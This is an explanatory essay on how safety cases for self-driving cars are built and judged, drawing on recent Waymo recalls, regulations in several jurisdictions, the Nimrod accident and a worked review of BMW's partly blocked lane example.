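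Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not hurt anyone. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car stopping for a school bus and then driving around it while children were getting off. The school district in Austin reported about 20 illegal passes that school year, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA in December, which for software usually means a remote update.

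A sensing limit probably does not explain the Atlanta case, because the car stopped at first. More likely, the rule for when it could move again was missing or wrong. The later passes in Austin suggest a second mistake, which was assuming that the first update had solved the problem. Waymo's release criteria include road rules, so the safety case had a place for this hazard, but that did not ensure that the tests covered enough different encounters with school buses.

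### Closed freeway lanes and police signals

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 taxis after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Five months later, a similar failure led California to bar the company's cars from freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said that three cars had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and that another had tried to get past a highway patrol car holding back traffic. The department called the taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety" (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

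Days after the ban, Waymo filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the filing with NHTSA listed 11 entries into closed lanes and no final fix. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

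The published accounts do not establish why the cars entered the lanes. A sensor might have missed a cone or a sign in the dark. But Waymo's description also covers cars that kept driving in a closed lane, where there would usually be more cones, workers or machines to detect. This suggests that the software lacked an adequate rule for recognising that the car was in a closed lane and leaving it. If the software relied on a map that showed the lane as open, that would also be a wrong assumption. After the June recall, Waymo should have searched for other ways a car could enter a closed lane, and the November entries show that if it did, the search was incomplete.

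The fault behind the hand-signal recall is harder to classify. Recognising a gesture is a perception task, and the software may have misread the officer. But if it recognised the officer and moved off anyway, the fault was in the rule for how long to wait. Waymo has reportedly updated the software to address the problem. In this recall, as with the Atlanta school bus and the Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian, the danger arose when a stopped car began to move again. Developers should therefore require separate evidence that it is safe to set off, and test setting off as thoroughly as braking.

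Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways is a reasonable response until the company can show that the cars recognise a closure. They have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but a good record on city streets is weak evidence about closed freeway lanes, where a single failure could kill several road workers. The ban applied only to freeways, so the company could keep operating where the evidence was much stronger. To justify lifting the ban, the state would also need to know how many closures the cars had handled correctly, because 11 failures in 100 encounters would be far worse than 11 in 100,000.

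### What an update reopens

Every fix changes the car that the safety case describes. Wagner and Carlan recommend linking each claim to its supporting evidence and to the part of the system it concerns, so that software can identify the affected claims when a part changes. For example, an update that keeps the car out of closed lanes could also affect claims unrelated to construction sites.

| Claim | After the update |
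|---|---|
| The car stays out of closed lanes | Reopen, because this is the behaviour that the update changes |
| The car rarely brakes without a reason | Reopen, because it may now brake for cones beside an open lane |
| The car rarely gets stranded | Reopen, because it may stop at closures and wait for help |
| Remote staff can answer in time | Reopen if the car will ask more questions |
| The lidar detects stopped vehicles early enough | Keep if the detection software and its processing time stay the same |
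| Brake hardware rarely fails | Keep |

The claim about remote staff is easy to overlook, but the San Francisco power outage showed that cars can quickly end up waiting at junctions when they send staff too many questions. Retraining a neural network would mean checking many more claims again.

A developer that reopens a claim does not always have to repeat every test. It can concentrate on the old recordings in which the new software decides differently from the previous version. Waymo also uses data from earlier versions to predict how a new one will perform, provided that the data are still relevant. The safety case needs evidence that they are, especially if the update changes how the car responds to other drivers.

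Releasing the update to part of the fleet first limits the harm if the prediction is wrong. Waymo's cars drove roughly 4 million miles a week in the spring of 2026. Suppose cars with the new version drive a twentieth of those miles, or 200,000 a week. At Waymo's average rate, they would have an injury crash about once in seven weeks, so even a doubling would take months to notice. But if they normally brake hard once every 1,000 miles, or about 200 times a week, an increase to 260 would stand out within a week, because chance alone rarely changes that number by more than about 30.

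The new version may brake hard more often because it stops for closures that the old version ignored. Engineers have to review the recordings to judge whether the braking is dangerous before they expand the release. They should also wait to settle the claim about closed lanes until the updated cars have met enough real closures, because the first school bus update apparently did not work well enough on the road.

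## Judging a safety case from outside

California needs to know how many lane closures Waymo's cars have handled correctly before it lets them back onto freeways, and Waymo holds the recordings that would show this. Other outside assessors have the same problem, because the developer built the car, wrote the safety argument and collected most of the evidence. How well assessors can judge a safety case depends largely on what they are legally allowed to see and whether they look for reasons to reject the case.

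### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum voted on identical rules under two agreements, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no such mutual recognition.

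Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations notified the members on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and the regulation takes effect after six months unless at least 13 of the 62 members (more than a fifth) object. That is unlikely, because more than half of the members voted in June, all in favour.

According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft text requires a manufacturer to show that its driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer does this with a safety case and an audited safety management system, meaning the company's processes for finding and dealing with risks. The driving system must have a safe fallback for failures. Once the cars are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them and report significant safety events to the authorities.

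Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. But the draft sets no numerical performance limits. One requirement, for example, is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The draft therefore gives an authority no figure to use in deciding whether 5 failures in 10 million encounters is acceptable.

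Mutual recognition makes this vagueness more serious. A manufacturer with an approval from one member country can sell the car in the others without further checks, so it has a reason to apply wherever it expects the easiest review. Common guidance on how to apply the rules would help, but the forum will vote on it in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The first reviews could therefore start without it.

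Documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs show that governments are already discussing amendments. Japan wants to examine end-to-end models because investigators may be unable to find out why one caused an accident. Britain has raised the question of what a car should do when remote support fails to arrive. The European Commission has proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan would have been useful in the San Francisco blackout.

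### What a European assessor can inspect

The EU's own rules for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), cover vehicles that drive in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. They don't cover BMW's traffic-jam system, which comes under an older UN regulation. An amendment in March 2026 removed the limit on how many self-parking vehicles a manufacturer can get approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

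The manufacturer divides its documents into three parts. A short information document becomes part of the approval. The authority keeps a longer package that explains the design and the safety concept. The hazard analysis and validation results are confidential and stay with the manufacturer, which must open them for inspection, for example at its own offices. The assessor can therefore see the most important evidence, but the public can't.

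The authority uses spot checks to find out whether the argument is logical and whether the manufacturer did what the documents describe. It also tests the vehicle on a track and in traffic, and simulates faults in individual units. These simulated faults could reveal a standby computer that fails to take over, but not a problem like the network deadlock that Fu and colleagues found, which arose only after two failures in a particular order.

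If a failure prevents the vehicle from driving, it must stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It may set off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. After a crash, the vehicle must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition. This requirement might not have prevented the Cruise taxi from dragging the pedestrian, because the taxi was pulling over to reach that condition.

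Unlike the draft UN text, the EU regulation suggests a number, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for cars, trucks, buses and coaches. That is ten times the human rate in BMW's traffic-jam example, so it would be far too lenient in a similar domain. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. They must also show that the system does not increase risk in any safety-relevant scenario, which is stricter than a limit on total risk.

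The safety management system needs a separate certificate, valid for at most three years. The manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety even after approval.

### Britain, China and the United States

Britain's government has drafted a Statement of Safety Principles to put the careful and competent driver standard in its 2024 Act into practice. The principles include obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards and protecting vulnerable road users. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the transport technology association ITS UK, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. Without these, a developer and a regulator who accept all the principles could still disagree about whether a particular car meets them.

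HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), an earlier report for Britain's transport department, is more specific, although it mainly concerns low-speed vehicles. It proposes that the manufacturer submit a safety case report about the vehicle and the operator submit another about the place where it will run. A shuttle tested only in Greenwich and Coventry could not get approval for Milton Keynes. This makes sense for a shuttle on a fixed route but would be impractical for a car sold for use on every motorway.

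HORIBA MIRA proposes that the developer send the regulator a report instead of the full safety case, which may be too large to scrutinise. The developer would then choose what to leave out, so the regulator needs the power to ask for the rest. The 2024 Act provides some protection by making it a crime for an authorised company to withhold safety information or give false information.

China plans to introduce a mandatory standard in July 2027. Li Jun, a professor at Tsinghua University, describes the change in Sina Auto's *中国工程院院士李骏：自动驾驶安全进入Safety Case时代* (2026). Besides meeting a list of clauses, companies will also have to explain why the system is safe in its operational design domain, what data support this, what the argument depends on and what risk remains. The standard will also make reporting from cars in service a legal duty.

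In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety rule specifically covers automated driving systems. Federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, as Sidley points out, so a safety case would not easily fit into such a standard. A bill introduced in February 2026 would expand NHTSA's authority. The agency is taking comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. In California, a company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before it can run driverless cars.

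| Rules | Who must be convinced first | What outsiders can see | Who may refuse or intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | An approval authority in one member country | Little, because the case and the reports go to authorities | That authority, and countries that decline to apply the regulation |
| EU | A national approval authority | Not the hazard analysis, which is confidential | That authority, and member states, which can regulate operation on their roads |
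| Britain | The government | The principles, but not the full case | The government |
| China, planned | The industry ministry | Little, because the reports go to authorities | The industry ministry |
| US federal | Nobody | Recall filings and crash reports | NHTSA, once the cars are on the road |
| California | The Department of Motor Vehicles | Crash reports and permit decisions | The department, which can suspend or restrict a permit |

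California has the clearest record of using its power, but it acted against Cruise only after a pedestrian had been hurt, and against Waymo only after cars had entered closed lanes. The European approach gives an authority a better chance of finding a problem beforehand, if the authority has enough experts to understand what it is inspecting.

### When the paperwork assumes the answer

On 2 September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that careful work on the safety case would have revealed the danger of fuel reaching a hot air duct and prevented the accident.

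The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a document to complete. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not check the work properly before supporting it. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, written by people who know the aircraft, and wanted to call them "risk cases".

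Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the format itself encourages this kind of mistake. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and explain away the rest, a tendency called confirmation bias. Leveson proposed that analysts instead assume the system is unsafe and look for ways it could cause an accident.

When only an automated car's camera detects a stopped vehicle, an engineer who expects the majority of sensors to be right may record the detection as false. If the vehicle was really there, this honest mistake would make the other sensors' miss rates too low in the safety case.

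Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that the EU rules don't resolve the uncertainty before approval, and leave authorities and manufacturers to keep adjusting the rules and the technology afterwards. In Eriksson's view, this makes members of the public subjects in an experiment that continues on the road.

The description is largely fair. No affordable test programme can demonstrate a very low death rate before release, so some of the evidence has to come from public roads. Keeping the cars off the road indefinitely would also lead to deaths if they are safer than human drivers. But researchers who run a medical trial limit its size, decide in advance when to stop and normally publish the results. Road users who never agreed to take part deserve at least these safeguards, and confidential monitoring reports do not provide them.

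### Why regulators still ask for safety cases

HORIBA MIRA advised against detailed rules because the technology is changing quickly and engineers have no standard method for showing that it is safe. A fixed test can also miss dangers similar to the one it covers. The EU regulation requires a vehicle driving at up to 60 km/h to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, but a jogger runs at about twice that speed. If the vehicle can no longer avoid the jogger, the regulation lets it reduce the severity of the crash instead, provided the manufacturer shows, with an argument, that this increases safety.

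A safety case can also address risks that combine. The British military kept safety cases after the Nimrod accident, and the UK government's *Air System Safety Cases* explains that a simple risk assessment is not enough for complex aircraft because it does not show how risks accumulate or affect one another. Similarly, testing a car's sensors and brakes separately would not reveal the combined risk when rain affects both.

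The strongest defence of safety cases is still that a written argument lets others challenge its assumptions, such as the independence of three channels. Fixed tests are useful as a minimum because they are hard to evade by argument. The EU combines fixed tests with a safety case, which seems better than relying on either alone.

### Looking for reasons why the claim is false

One response to Leveson's objection is to write the doubts into the argument. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method called eliminative argumentation, in which confidence grows as engineers find defeaters and rule them out. They distinguish three kinds, which the partly blocked lane can illustrate:

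- a rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, such as a fleet recording in which two channels missed a stopped vehicle;
- an undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, such as re-enactments that all used the same model of car;
- an undercutting defeater attacks the reasoning, such as a common cause that makes multiplying the miss rates invalid.

Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, builds on this idea. Engineers must state a justification for every step in the argument, look for defeaters, and record how they dealt with each one. They can show that a defeater is wrong, change the car or the claim, or openly accept the remaining doubt. The aim is to support the argument so well that no credible new information would overturn it. Engineers can work toward that for perception on public roads, but they are unlikely to reach it.

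The evidence that these methods work is limited. Most of it comes from examples and case studies, which show that engineers can apply the methods to large systems, but not that the systems become safer. A developer can also list easy defeaters and leave out the dangerous ones, so an assessor should ask who wrote the list and whether any defeater on it led to a change in the car. If none did, the search for defeaters was probably not serious.

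### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers want to calculate how confident a reader should be in the whole argument. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the four goals in the blocked-lane branch. If the doubts are independent, the confidence that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Without that assumption, it could be from 80% to 95%.

Overall confidence in a safety case depends heavily on the method used to combine confidence in its individual claims. For an argument with 100 necessary claims, each held with 99% confidence, overall confidence is only 37% if the doubts are independent and zero in the worst case, where the doubts add up. Averaging avoids such low numbers but can hide a fatal weakness. If three necessary goals are at 99% and one is at 40%, the average is 84%, although confidence in the top claim should be no higher than 40%.

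In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed published methods for such calculations. They showed that the methods can produce implausible results, and found little evidence that engineers could rely on them. They advised validating the methods before using them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

Safety assessments can't avoid numbers altogether. Conservative Bayesian inference, for example, needs the developer's prior confidence as an input. Bloomfield and Rushby sensibly suggest checking first that every step is sound and has no unresolved defeater, and only then estimating the remaining doubt. An assessor can use such estimates to decide what to examine next, but a regulator should not approve a car because its argument scored 95%.

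### Independent assessors and published cases

Independent assessment is the usual remedy for a developer's bias. The UK government's *Type Airworthiness Safety Assessment*, a draft rule for military aircraft, subjects claims, arguments and evidence to independent evaluation. For automated vehicles, an industry best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2025) helps assessors identify gaps and evaluate uncertainties in a structured way.

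The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft was flawed even though it had an independent adviser, so it is not enough for the assessor to be a separate company. The assessor also needs the raw data, time to work through them and the power to withhold approval. It helps if the developer cannot easily replace an assessor who withholds it. A regulator can ask the assessor to list the claims it rejected and what the developer then did.

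Outsiders can find errors in a safety case if they get enough detail. In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues found logical fallacies in published safety arguments. Readers of BMW's paper can spot its misprinted miss rates by comparing them with the test counts it gives, which they couldn't have done if BMW had published only its conclusion.

Publishing everything would reveal trade secrets and perhaps help attackers. But a developer could publish its claims, limits, test counts and accepted risks without giving away its software.

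### A reviewer's procedure

A reviewer with limited time can ask the questions below in order. The scope and the limit come first because they are quick to check and because good evidence is useless if it supports the wrong claim. Hardware faults come before sensing because a silent fault changes how many working channels the car has.

| Question | A weak answer |
|---|---|
| What exactly does the claim cover? | "Safe on motorways", without a software version, weather limits or a definition of failure |
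| Where does the risk limit come from? | A national average for all roads, or a target chosen after the tests |
| How did you look for missing hazards? | "Our list is complete" |
| What happens if a part fails without an alarm? | "Diagnostics catch 99%", taken from a table and never tested with injected faults |
| How often do the sensors miss this hazard? | An average score for all objects in a public dataset |
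| What could make several channels fail together? | "They use different technologies" |
| Which assumption would change your decision if it were wrong? | One final figure, with no alternative calculation |
| What would make you withdraw the claim after release? | "We monitor the fleet continuously", without a threshold |

A weak answer shows where the reviewer should ask for data, though it doesn't prove that the car is dangerous. The reviewer should not approve the claim until the data arrive.

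### The partly blocked lane under review

BMW's example includes enough numbers for an outside reviewer to try judging it, although it is not the full safety case for the production car. BMW calculated that the original design exceeds the risk limit, so the review covers the redesigned car, which limits its speed relative to traffic in the neighbouring lane.

The simulation's scope may be too narrow, because it includes only vehicles that protrude at least 1 m into the lane. A car 1.9 m wide, centred in a lane 3.5 m wide, has 0.8 m on each side, so it would also hit a vehicle that protrudes 0.9 m. The developer should show how wide the lanes are or simulate smaller intrusions.

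The reviewer needs the human death rate for collisions with partly blocking vehicles. The budget for this hazard is 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human rate for all traffic-jam hazards. If only 2% of the deaths under human driving come from these collisions, human drivers cause 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ such deaths per hour, and the automated car could be five times as dangerous in this situation without exceeding its budget. That might be acceptable under a limit on total risk, but not under a rule like the EU's that compares each scenario with human driving.

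The example assumes that monitoring catches broken hardware, so a component is almost never broken when the lane is blocked. A reviewer should ask how rare that combination has to be. If one channel has silently stopped detecting anything, the other two must both detect the vehicle. Even if each misses only 4 in 10,000, at least one of them will miss about 8 in 10,000, which is 1,600 times the limit of 5 in 10 million. A silent fault present for one hour in every 1,600 would therefore use up the whole limit. If such a fault typically lasts ten hours of driving before anyone notices, it can occur at most once in 16,000 hours, and that leaves no allowance for ordinary misses.

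The sensing evidence consists of 1,000 re-enactments. The car may drive at night and in tunnels, so the reviewer should ask how many of the re-enactments took place in each, and what the miss rates were there.

The reviewer should also ask for the results of each test, not just the totals. One channel missed the vehicle once and another missed it twice. If the single miss happened in the same test as one of the other two, the vote failed once in 1,000 tests, which is 2,000 times the permitted rate. If the channels failed independently, their misses would overlap like this in only about one in 500 such test series.

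The speed cap raises the hardest question. It makes late detection less dangerous, but two channels may still miss the vehicle completely in about 11 of every million encounters. If the cap does not change that rate, the car can stay within its budget only if the chance of death in such a collision is below

10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1.1 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.5%,

compared with the 10% that the engineers originally assumed. A much lower crash speed could achieve this, but nobody outside can check without knowing the cap and the new risk figure. On the published evidence, a reviewer should refuse to accept this branch and ask for both numbers, the test-by-test results and a measured limit on silent faults.
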